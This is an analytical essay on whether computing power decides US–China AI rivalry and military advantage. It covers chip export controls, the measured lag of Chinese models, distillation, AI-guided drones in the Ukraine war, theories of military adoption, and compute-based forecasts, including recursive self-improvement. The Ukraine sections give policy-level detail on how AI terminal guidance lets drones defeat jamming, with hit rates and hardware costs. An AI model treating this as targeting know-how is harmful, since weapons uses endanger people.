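A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Huawei chips would test the capability claim better than V3 does, because those chips really are worse. Huawei has shown that large-scale training on them is possible. In 2025 its researchers described training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. The chips reached 30 per cent of their peak speed, compared with around 40 per cent for Meta's H100s. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said was trained only on Huawei hardware. Neither model was among the best in the world at general tasks.

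Evidence suggests that the leading Chinese language models of 2026 relied on Nvidia chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, analysed six of them from four developers and concluded that they showed traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those developers could only rent or smuggle. The historian Chris Miller reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said Moonshot had probably trained part of its K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Miller adds that ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly trained models abroad too. None of this is proof, but if DePue is right, the American controls limited how many new chips Chinese developers had without keeping the newest generation from them.

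DeepSeek has had trouble replacing Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips but had gone back to Nvidia's for training after repeated failures. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that DeepSeek is now moving to Ascend again. Rewriting its software for the new chips could delay its next models even if the hardware is adequate.

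### Which way the confounders push

Some confounders shorten the measured lag and make chips look less important than they are, while others lengthen it for reasons mostly unrelated to chips.

| Confounder | Measured lag | Importance of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips | Shorter | Understated |
| Distillation and copied methods | Shorter | Understated |
| American companies testing models for longer before release | Shorter | Understated |
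| Less money for Chinese developers | Longer | Overstated |
| Chinese interest in cheap, widely used models | Longer | Overstated |

Most measures of the lag use public release dates, but OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. A ChinaTalk article adds two months to Epoch's seven-month figure for this reason, though the adjustment is a personal estimate.

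Chinese AI developers also have less money than their American competitors. BOFIT cites an estimate that American companies spent about ten times as much on data centres in 2025 as Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even without export controls, they could not have bought as many chips or paid for as much research as the American companies. China is less short of talent, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees there.

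Chan also argues that Chinese companies and officials care more about efficiency, adoption and AI in machines than about having the best model. Developers who aim for cheap models will look further behind on a test that ignores price. But scarce chips are one reason they do so, so hardware is partly responsible for this effect.

Beijing refused the 600,000 H200s, which would have added about 13 per cent to IFP's figure for China's compute in 2026, so American policy is responsible for only part of the shortage. The refusal does not distort the test of the capability claim, because that claim is about what happens to developers without chips, whoever withholds them.

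Whether to count capability gained through distillation and leaks depends on the question. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers could do with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. The gap in homegrown ability is clearly larger than seven months. But a government that fears what a rival can do with AI also has to count the capability derived from the United States, as long as the rival can keep obtaining it.

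### Late effects or faster substitutes

People who think the controls work say the lag hasn't grown yet partly because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, could buy H800s for a year and then H20s, and used smuggled and rented chips. Chips also stay useful for several years, so a company that loses access to new ones falls behind gradually while its rivals keep buying. Miller calls the original controls prescient and expects the November rule to make Chinese developers cut back their plans. Anthropic wants tighter controls because it sees compute as the main limit on Chinese developers.

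Statements from Chinese companies support this view. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for him than money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, leaving little for research. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years.

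Reactions to the November rule were similar. Tencent said it might need longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," its president, Martin Lau, told investors. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Executives are unlikely to invent a shortage that makes their own companies look weak, although they do have reasons to warn shareholders about risks and to blame outside events for delays.

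A competing view is that the controls speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Nvidia still had 55 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, according to Hutong, and every customer that loses access to its chips has to look for a Chinese supplier. Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT chip. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the American curbs give China "a window period to grow ourselves".

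The two readings are compatible because they concern different periods. More demand does not produce more chips while SMIC's factories are already full and memory is scarce, so substitutes can do little for Chinese developers in 2027. Over a longer period, guaranteed customers might pay for new factories and better designs, but much depends on whether China can get or build the machines for those factories. The MATCH Act, a bill before the American Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to further restrict sales of those machines. Epoch projects that Huawei's share will fall, which suggests that substitution is not yet keeping up with Nvidia, even if Huawei's output grows every year.

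### The lag in 2027

The formula above gives a rough forecast. IFP expected China's compute to grow 1.9-fold in 2027, from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100 equivalents, including 2.8 million rented. If American compute grows 2.6-fold, as the world's did over the past year, the compute gap would widen by a factor of about 1.4 even without the November rule. That would add a month and a half to China's lag if effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If the rule ended all renting and nothing replaced it, China would have six million H100 equivalents, the gap would double, and the lag would grow by just over three months.

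If the lag starts at seven months, it would therefore grow to eight and a half months without the rule and to a little over ten with perfect enforcement. Ahmed's figure of up to nine months lies between the two. In ChinaTalk's model, about half of the spread in results comes from the rule's reach, which depends on its scope, how many licences officials approve, and leaks. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of the country's frontier compute by just over a month by the end of 2028. The resulting delay in capability would probably be shorter.

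By IFP's figures, losing distillation would add about 6.5 months to Chinese developers' lag, more than three times as much as losing all rented chips. American companies' efforts to protect their models could therefore affect the lag more than the rule does.

| Account | Expected lag at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| The newest generation is necessary | Well over a year and growing, if the rule is enforced |
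| Total compute matters more than the generation | About nine or ten months |
| Chinese developers depend on distillation | About 13 months or more if American companies block it, otherwise little change |
| Skill and better methods make up for chips | Four to seven months |
| Controls speed up Chinese substitutes | Longer in 2027, then shorter as Chinese output grows |

Ding would expect the lag to matter less than how widely each country uses AI, though diffusion theory does not predict the lag itself. BOFIT reports that AI use in China grew from 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to about 140 trillion a day in March 2026.

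Results will take time to appear. The 90 days end in February 2027, and a developer that loses its rented chips then may already have trained the models it releases that spring. A lag of nine or ten months at the end of the year could be an ordinary fluctuation, since Epoch has recorded lags of four to 14 months. A four-month lag would be strong evidence against the claim that the newest generation is necessary, but only if the developer could show that it had trained its model without smuggled or rented Blackwell chips.

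## Drones and AI in the war in Ukraine

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of fast chips, but the AI on a Ukrainian drone usually runs on one small computer that costs less than the drone. Russia and Ukraine have both put AI into weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Their war is a chance to see whether newer chips give an army an advantage in combat.

### What the drones carry

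The most common armed drone in the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small four-rotor aircraft. Its pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and usually crashes it into the target with an explosive on board. Ukraine built more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Bondar wrote it after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

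AI mostly helps in the last stretch of the flight. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the screen and flips a switch. One program then follows the target through the video while another steers the drone towards it. Russian troops place jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres around valuable vehicles, but the drone can get past them because it no longer needs its radio link. It also avoids the delay in the video link, which can be two or three seconds. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

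The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module with a camera and a small computer that does all this and costs 50 to 100 dollars. More expensive drones often carry Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots. Its design is from the same generation as the A100, one generation before Hopper.

Guidance needs little computing power. Suppose a recognition program takes 10 billion operations per video frame and processes 30 frames a second, for a total of 300 billion operations a second. Nvidia rates its cheapest Jetson Orin module at 67 trillion operations a second, and iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives its price as $249. Even at a tenth of its rated speed, the module would have about 22 times the capacity the program needs. A newer chip could run a larger program, but Ukrainian developers train small models for narrow tasks so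 that cheap chips can run them.

### Hit rates with and without AI guidance

The best available figures on success rates come from Bondar's interviews.

| Who steers at the end | Missions that succeed |
|---|---|
| Most pilots, by hand | 10 to 15 per cent |
| Highly skilled pilots, by hand | 30 to 50 per cent |
| AI guidance | 70 to 80 per cent |

At a success rate of 15 per cent, an army uses about seven drones per hit, and at 75 per cent it uses 1.3. If a drone costs 500 dollars and the module another 100, the cost per hit falls from about 3,300 dollars to 800.

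Nobody has measured these rates independently. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell guidance systems. Units may also use the better drones against different targets, so the comparison could understate what AI adds if they save those drones for heavily jammed areas, or overstate it if they send them after large vehicles in the open. A strike on a tank can also count as a hit even if it misses the weak spot that would destroy the tank.

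If the figures are roughly right, guidance raises an ordinary pilot's results above an expert's. Training on the new functions takes a day at most. The new device narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, at least for the final seconds of an attack, whereas Biddle concluded from the Gulf War that new weapons would widen it. Somebody still has to find the target and get the drone there. One operator of a Ukrainian long-range drone told Bondar that he works from a 15-to-20-page plan that sets out the mission minute by minute.

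AI guidance cannot explain much of what happened in the war before 2025, because few drones had it. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the two million drones it produced that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted to raise the share to half in 2025, and called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That figure is too high, because if half of the drones become three or four times as likely to hit and the total number of drones stays the same, the number of hits slightly more than doubles.

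### How the two armies organised their drones

In 2024 Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Brigades can buy many of their own drones instead of waiting for the defence ministry to choose. Since 2024 units have also earned points by uploading videos of their strikes. Officials check the videos, and units can exchange the points for more equipment. The scheme sends drones to the units that use them best, and a manufacturer whose drones keep missing soon loses customers. But it favours hits that look clear on video over those that matter most to the battle.

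Close contact between soldiers and engineers can matter more than the quality of a drone's computer. In 2022, the American company Skydio sent Ukraine its X2 drone, which it had built to American military requirements from the early 2010s, when the enemy in Iraq and Afghanistan did little jamming. The X2's radio could not switch frequencies, so Russian jamming cut off the drones and ruined their reputation. Skydio's staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times in two years, and the company's next model could resist jamming and navigate without satellite signals.

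Russia copied much of this organisation. In 2024 its defence ministry set up Rubicon, a centre that develops drones, trains crews and sends its own units to the front, and in 2025 it created a separate branch for unmanned systems. Rubicon's crews focused their attacks on Ukrainian supply roads and drone pilots rather than the nearest trenches. Early in 2025 they helped to cut the main road to the Ukrainian troops occupying part of Russia's Kursk region, and in March Ukraine withdrew from most of the territory it held there.

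Many of the Russian drones over that road trailed a thin glass fibre that carried the pilot's commands and the video. A jammer cannot block signals in a cable, so these drones could resist jamming, as AI-guided drones can, without an advanced chip. Russia combined the fibre with Rubicon's choice of targets at Kursk and also had more soldiers there, including North Koreans, so it is uncertain how much organisation contributed.

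Ukraine and Russia have used some of the same AI hardware. The German-made Vector, a reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses in large numbers, carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin. Russia's V2U attack drone, which Ukrainian intelligence took apart, also carries one. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, the V2U probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. In August 2026, ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* reported another Jetson in a Russian cruise missile, although Ukrainian intelligence said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI.

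The United States has banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since 2022. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* reports that the missile's Jetson module went on sale a year after Nvidia closed its Russian offices. Nvidia replied that many resellers sell used modules. Export controls work badly on small, cheap parts that hobbyists also buy.

Software is harder to copy than hardware. Bondar reports that either side can reproduce captured hardware within weeks, but Ukrainian companies encrypt the programs on their drones to slow copying. Ukraine also has years of labelled combat footage for training its models. These advantages give Ukraine time, although Russia has by now developed its own guidance software.

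### Whether drones have revolutionised the war

Stephen Biddle applied his ideas about force employment to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches* (2023), an essay in Foreign Affairs. He argued that the tools were often new but the results resembled those of the world wars, because both armies had adapted in ways that cancelled much of the new weapons' effect. For example, he estimated that artillery caused about eight casualties per hundred shells in Ukraine, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. That increase is large but took place gradually over a century, and in Biddle's view a revolution requires dramatic and sudden change.

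Biddle also compared campaigns within the war. Ukraine broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv in September 2022 but failed against deep, prepared defences the next summer. His later essay, *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, attributes the different outcomes mainly to the difference in defences. Weapons changed much less than results between the two campaigns, which supports his explanation, although by 2023 Russia also had more soldiers at the front and vast minefields.

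Biddle wrote both essays before either side had FPV drones in the millions. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that the war now meets the criteria for a revolution in military affairs. He points to large numbers of cheap, precise weapons, the growing difficulty of moving troops, and the networks that connect sensors with weapons. By 2025, drones caused the majority of casualties according to most estimates, and Russian infantry often attacked in groups of two or three because drones quickly found larger groups.

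Evidence from 2026 gives his side more support. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) describes Hornet drones that fly over 100 miles to a rough area and then use AI to find military vehicles there. It quotes George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, who takes such strikes on Russian supplies as evidence that the war is "not a stalemate". Izvestia Kyiv, citing The Telegraph, reports that the range of Ukrainian strikes grew from 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front. It attributes much of the increase to a control centre set up in 2026 to coordinate deep strikes, so the drones and their organisation improved at the same time.

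Other developments fit Biddle's expectation that armies adapt. Russia captured less than one per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025 despite its new drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia sent faster, jet-powered drones against Ukrainian cities and how Ukraine developed interceptor drones. The Ukrainian General Staff claims that Ukraine shot down nearly 60 per cent of the jet drones over three months, mostly with existing means such as fighter aircraft (UA.News, *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*). *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article, describes the war in terms of the "Red Queen effect", in which rivals have to keep improving just to hold their positions.

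Zagorodnyuk and Biddle disagree partly because they use different definitions. Zagorodnyuk looks for new technology that forces lasting changes in doctrine and organisation, which the war has clearly produced. Biddle looks for a sharp change in battlefield results, and two years of slow advances support his view so far. A breakthrough against deep, well-manned defences after drones had cut off their supplies would be strong evidence against it. The newest chips don't matter much to either argument, since the drones that changed the fighting were cheap and both armies could build them.

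### Who can adopt a new weapon

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory helps explain why these drones spread so quickly. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) attributes the pace of an innovation's spread to its cost and to how much a force must change the way it recruits, trains and fights. These changes are hardest for old organisations with a narrow idea of their job. Forces that cannot adopt an innovation may look for allies who have it or for ways to counter it.

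The table combines cost and reorganisation. The historical examples are among those Horowitz studied, and the last column extends his reasoning to the present.

| Cost | Reorganisation | Who adopts first | From history | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | Almost everyone | – | Guidance modules for drones |
| Low | Large | Young or flexible forces | Suicide bombing | Drone units with their own budgets and workshops |
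| High | Small | Rich states | Nuclear weapons | Advanced air-defence missiles |
| High | Large | Very few states | Aircraft carriers | Large AI models throughout intelligence and planning |

A module that costs 100 dollars and takes a day to learn should spread to both sides almost at once, and it did. Separate drone units should have given Ukraine a longer advantage over Russia's older and more rigid army. They did for a time, but Russia began to copy them within about a year, faster than the theory would suggest, probably because of the pressure of a long war. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) makes the related argument that the United States lags in adapting to military AI because of its institutions, not its technology.

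Horowitz (2018) is cautious about what this means for AI. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many weapons and tasks possible. In one of its scenarios, AI developed by companies spreads quickly and narrows the gap between armed forces. In another, only the wealthiest countries can afford the computing. Drone guidance in Ukraine resembles the first scenario. Scharre (2026) expects a similar pattern beyond Ukraine and cites the American conflict with Iran as an early case in which cheap drones and AI helped the weaker side.

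### How slowly electricity changed armed forces

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt that a general-purpose technology levels the balance of power. Their *Engines of Power* (2021) traces how armed forces adopted electricity from the 1870s onwards in many separate uses, including searchlights, telegraphs, gun control and radio. Adoption was slow, as the dates for radio show.

| | Radio in navies | Radio in air forces |
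|---|---|---|
| Underlying discovery | 1888 | 1888 |
| First military equipment | 1900 (Britain) | 1916–1918 |
| Widespread use | 1914 (Britain) | 1938 (Germany) |

The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully. Captains were used to being in sole command at sea, and they disliked a device that let officials on land give them orders. Many forecasters wrongly expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies, while Bradley Fiske, the American officer who did most to electrify the navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

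Electricity also had an indirect effect through industry. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, and this shift helped the factories mass-produce weapons. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect the greatest benefits to go to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology.

They tested this by comparing Britain with Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian army sponsored electrical research and was the country's largest buyer of electrical equipment, but Russia had few electricians and no leading electrical company. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans listened to unencrypted Russian radio messages. The Germans took 100,000 prisoners. Russian submarines, however, were close to the British standard, so general backwardness does not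 seem to explain the failure in communications. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Russian submarines also depended on German engines and suffered when the war cut off supplies.

If AI follows the same course, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. The war in Ukraine does not yet contradict this. Ukraine placed its first large order of AI-guided drones twelve years after AlexNet, and the British fleet took just as long to get its first radios after radio waves were discovered. Ukraine hoped to buy AI guidance for half of all drones a year after that order. This would be much faster than anything in the history of military radio, but it would still be only one use of AI among many. Searchlights also spread quickly, but an army that had them could still be bad at using radio.

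Ukraine also drew on civilian skills in the way Ding and Dafoe describe. Respeecher, a company that made artificial voices for Hollywood, helped build the AI for Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises incoming drones and missiles by their sound. Each station costs about 500 dollars. When Russia introduces a new drone, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings and then updates every station remotely.

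### Large models in distant data centres

The case that chips matter is strongest away from the front, where officers use AI to sort intelligence and plan operations. Ukraine's Delta system, a shared digital map of the battlefield, takes in tens of terabytes of video, sound and text a day. Because AI analysis of recorded video uses a lot of computing power, Delta's developers reserve it for blurred or high-altitude footage that people find hard to read. More chips would therefore help Ukraine directly.

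How many chips an army needs depends on the kind of AI. Suppose it wants to watch 1,000 video feeds at once:

- A recognition program that takes 100 billion operations per frame, at 30 frames a second, needs 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in total. Five H100s can supply that at 30 per cent of their peak speed.
- A large general model that can describe what is happening might take 10¹⁴ operations per frame. At only one frame a second, the 1,000 feeds need 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 170 H100s.

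Even the second figure is tiny compared with China's stock, which the Institute for Progress put at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. China could give its armed forces a hundred times that amount without much effect on its companies. Russia is in a weaker position. TechSpot cites an estimate that smugglers brought 17 million dollars of Nvidia hardware into the country in 2023. At list prices, that would buy about 68,000 of the cheapest Jetson modules but fewer than 600 H100s at 30,000 dollars each. Smuggling on that scale can supply a drone campaign but not a large data centre.

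There is much less evidence about what large models achieve than about drones. The founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian company whose software transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian calls, says the software replaces 99 per cent of the human labour. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters reported the same year that researchers at a Chinese university claimed a system built on DeepSeek's model had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Speed alone does not show that the assessments were correct, and all of this evidence consists of claims or purchases by interested parties.

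A paper published in August by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that AI brought no strategic success in the American air strikes on Iran and did not change how America fights. AI may still have helped the planners, since strategic success depends on much besides finding targets. But the claim that an advantage in AI brings strategic success failed in an easy case, because the United States had the best models and far more chips than Iran.

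The paper attributes slow adoption to habits formed during decades of military dominance, slow procedures and a weakened industrial base. More chips would not solve any of these problems. A full-scale war with China might force the United States to overcome most of them, as the invasion forced Ukraine to, but the Carnegie Endowment warns that by then it could be too late. The United States would have to find alternatives to Chinese parts before it could build autonomous drones in large numbers.

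## Forecasts that a computing lead will decide the balance of power

The United States used the best AI models in the world in Iran and achieved no strategic success. Forecasters who expect compute to decide the balance of power have in mind much stronger AI and a longer lead. *2028*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, makes the fullest public case for this view. It describes two scenarios for the year 2028, one in which the United States has a commanding lead in AI and one in which China has almost caught up.

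### Anthropic's two scenarios

The argument leads from chips to world politics in five steps:

1. The United States and its allies keep a large lead in compute by stopping smuggling, closing foreign data centres to Chinese developers and restricting sales of chipmaking machines. They also cut off distillation.
2. American developers use their compute to train better models and run more experiments.
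3. Better models speed up AI research, and the American lead grows to between 12 and 24 months.
4. Governments and armed forces quickly adopt the new models, with new military capabilities reaching the field "in weeks, not years".
5. The leading country gains military, economic and diplomatic advantages, which attract allies and customers and strengthen the lead further.

If all this happens, China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months, but China uses them more widely in its economy and armed forces, and the balance of power shifts in its favour. Anthropic concedes that the side with the weaker models can come out ahead if it adopts AI faster. In this scenario, Huawei and Alibaba also win customers abroad with data centres full of older chips. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the newest generation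 decides the outcome.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin criticises a cruder version of the forecast that he finds in Washington, in which the first country to build human-level AI wins a permanent advantage. Anthropic instead expects a continuing contest on four fronts: model intelligence, adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability. It ranks intelligence first because better models also help with adoption and sales.

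Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It sells access to Claude, competes with cheap Chinese models and accuses Chinese developers of copying its work. It wants the American government to tighten chip controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. Ding complains in ChinAI that many people who could criticise the paper well now work for Anthropic or hope to. The paper's argument may still be right, but Anthropic has too much at stake to be relied on as the only source for how quickly AI will make a country more powerful.

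### The kind of lead the forecasts have in mind

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a shorter version of the argument in January 2025. He thought much would depend on whether China could obtain millions of chips. If the United States and China had equally good models, he expected China to put more talent and money into military uses and perhaps take a commanding lead, "not just for AI but for everything".

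The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* a few months later. It treats each country's share of the world's compute as a major influence on how fast its AI research can progress. According to *Compute Forecast*, the project assumes that the United States has 87 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2026 and China has 11 per cent. In the scenario, Chinese spies make up some of the shortfall by stealing an American model. Such a theft could erase a lead that cost billions of dollars in chips, so the forecast depends on computer security as well as compute.

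Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report, expects access to compute to play a "decisive role" in whether the United States leads in AI. She thinks the country with the most compute will enter a self-reinforcing cycle, because it can train the best systems and run the experiments that lead to better methods. She wants the United States to keep the most powerful data centres for itself and its closest allies and to supply other partners with less.

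In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect economic and military power to follow AI capability more and more closely. The paper is mainly about where companies build data centres and how quickly those centres get electricity. In its financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about 550 million dollars over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled.

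Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, connects compute to power differently. He told the podcast *Faster, Please!* in August 2026 that his report *Voltcraft* is about which country's chips the rest of the world installs. Developers who learn to program American chips are more likely to build on American software, and countries that depend on Chinese chips may expose themselves to spying. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports a more directly military forecast by David Deptula, a retired American general, who thinks a shortage of compute would be "catastrophic".

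All of these forecasts rest mainly on total compute. Anthropic mentions the quality of American chips as well as their number, but most of its figures are totals. Fedasiuk even expects large clusters of Blackwell chips to be enough to improve frontier AI another tenfold, by automating research, before Rubin chips make a difference.

Forecasters disagree about what limits total compute. CNAS (2026) quotes the head of TSMC, who says the constraint is the supply of silicon wafers, not electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote the head of Microsoft, who says his biggest problem is electricity. A new generation of chips eases both shortages if it does more computation per wafer and per megawatt, but building more factories and power stations would also ease them.

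### Whether more compute can produce a lead of two years

A lead of 12 to 24 months would be about two to three and a half times the average lag that Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If both countries used the same methods, that advantage would put Chinese developers log *k* ÷ log *g* years behind, where *k* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute and *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

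| Yearly growth of effective compute | Lead from an 11-fold gap | Gap needed for a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 14 months | 64-fold |
| 12 times | 12 months | 144-fold |
| 41 times | 8 months | about 1,700-fold |

An 11-fold gap therefore gives a lead near the bottom of Anthropic's range. Faster progress shortens the lead in months, but each month then represents a larger difference in capability. To get a 24-month lead from a gap of this size, the leader has to improve faster than the follower, which it could do by keeping its methods secret or using better AI in its research.

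The forecasters also disagree about whether the gap in compute is growing. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output will equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Fedasiuk told Faster, Please! that the United States makes about 20 times as much compute as China, but that the ratio could fall to eight by 2028. The AI Futures Project's figures for compute inside each country imply that the ratio will fall from about eight to one in 2026 to just over five to one at the end of the decade, when the United States would have 84 per cent and China almost 16.

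Fedasiuk warns that the result depends on whether one counts chips, electricity or performance. If American developers had eight times the usable compute of Chinese ones, the formula would give a lead of ten months at 12-fold annual growth, which is below Anthropic's range.

Egan wrote in July 2025 that the gap between American and Chinese AI should widen if technical trends continued and the controls increasingly hindered China, but the British AI Security Institute's estimates of the lag fell in 2026. Egan could answer that Chinese developers got around the controls. However, a forecast that depends on full enforcement is less useful to a government that can't fully enforce its rules.

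### When AI speeds up AI research

Ding's main objection to Anthropic is that electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to have their effects. The best reply is that none of these technologies could do the work of the engineers who improved them. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, each improvement makes the next one easier, and AI might also help businesses and armies reorganise around it. Ding spends only a few sentences on this possibility, which a reader who liked his book called an analytical mistake in a comment under the ChinAI article.

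In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study how strong this feedback is. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers hired no more people and bought no more chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This depends on whether better AI raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

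They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised that productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure is rising.

The threshold depends partly on how much algorithmic efficiency must improve to add one point. Each 1 per cent improvement adds about 0.065 points, so a full point takes an improvement of roughly 15 per cent. If improvements become harder to find in the same proportion, research must become about 15 per cent more productive with each point to maintain its pace.

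Suppose a developer's staff and chips stay the same while its models gain ten points. To maintain the pace, its research productivity would have to rise by 15 per cent per point, or about fourfold in total (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.0). If it rises by only 9 per cent per point, the total increase is 2.4-fold (1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4), and progress slows to about 60 per cent of its original speed.

Feedback below the threshold can still magnify a lead. At the estimated rate, AI supplies about 60 per cent of the extra research effort that each new point requires (9 ÷ 15). If a developer permanently increases its human research effort by 10 per cent, the resulting better models add about 6 per cent, the next models add 3.6 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 25 per cent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a different model, in which more productive research can also speed up progress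 without making the feedback self-amplifying. Anthropic's third step therefore doesn't require runaway acceleration, as long as the leader benefits more than the follower.

A lead of seven points, the difference between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, would make the leader's research about 1.8 times as productive if each point adds 9 per cent (1.09⁷ ≈ 1.8). That advantage is large only if the follower cannot use the leader's models. Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their own research. An American company can prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it gives up the revenue that would pay for more chips.

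The figures behind these calculations are weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by the research organisation METR in which technical workers thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview puts the figure at about four. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In July 2026, two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), called its calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

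The feedback may also extend beyond AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes how advances in one field of research can help others, and how a growing economy can pay for more research. Under some conditions, these two effects together overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Slower adoption of AI across the economy would weaken the second effect, so the reply to Ding depends partly on the fast diffusion he doubts.

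The need to run experiments could slow the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. If researchers need experiments to tell good ideas from bad ones, a million AI researchers will soon be waiting for chips to become available. This would make a runaway acceleration less likely, but it would also make chips more important in the contest between countries, because the country with more chips could test more ideas. If clever AI could skip most experiments, a country with few chips and one very good model might catch up quickly. Attempts to measure how far researchers can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive.

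AI could become very good at AI research without improving as much at anything else. Developers can automatically score a model on whether it makes a program faster, but scoring a plan for moving an army is much harder. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such narrow capabilities from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy. If most progress is narrow, the leader could pull further ahead in AI research but gain little military or economic advantage.

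### From a better model to wide use

Anthropic's claim that armies can field new AI capabilities within weeks has a narrow basis. Ding checked the source it cites and found a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ukrainian teams can update a drone's software or a network of microphones that quickly, but they already have the units, suppliers and trained operators in place. An army that has never used a large model to plan operations has to decide who may rely on it, connect it to classified records and retrain its staff.

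Businesses also show little sign of rapid effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Executives may overlook small gains, and most of the past three years came before the strongest models, but the survey fits Ding's account better than Anthropic's.

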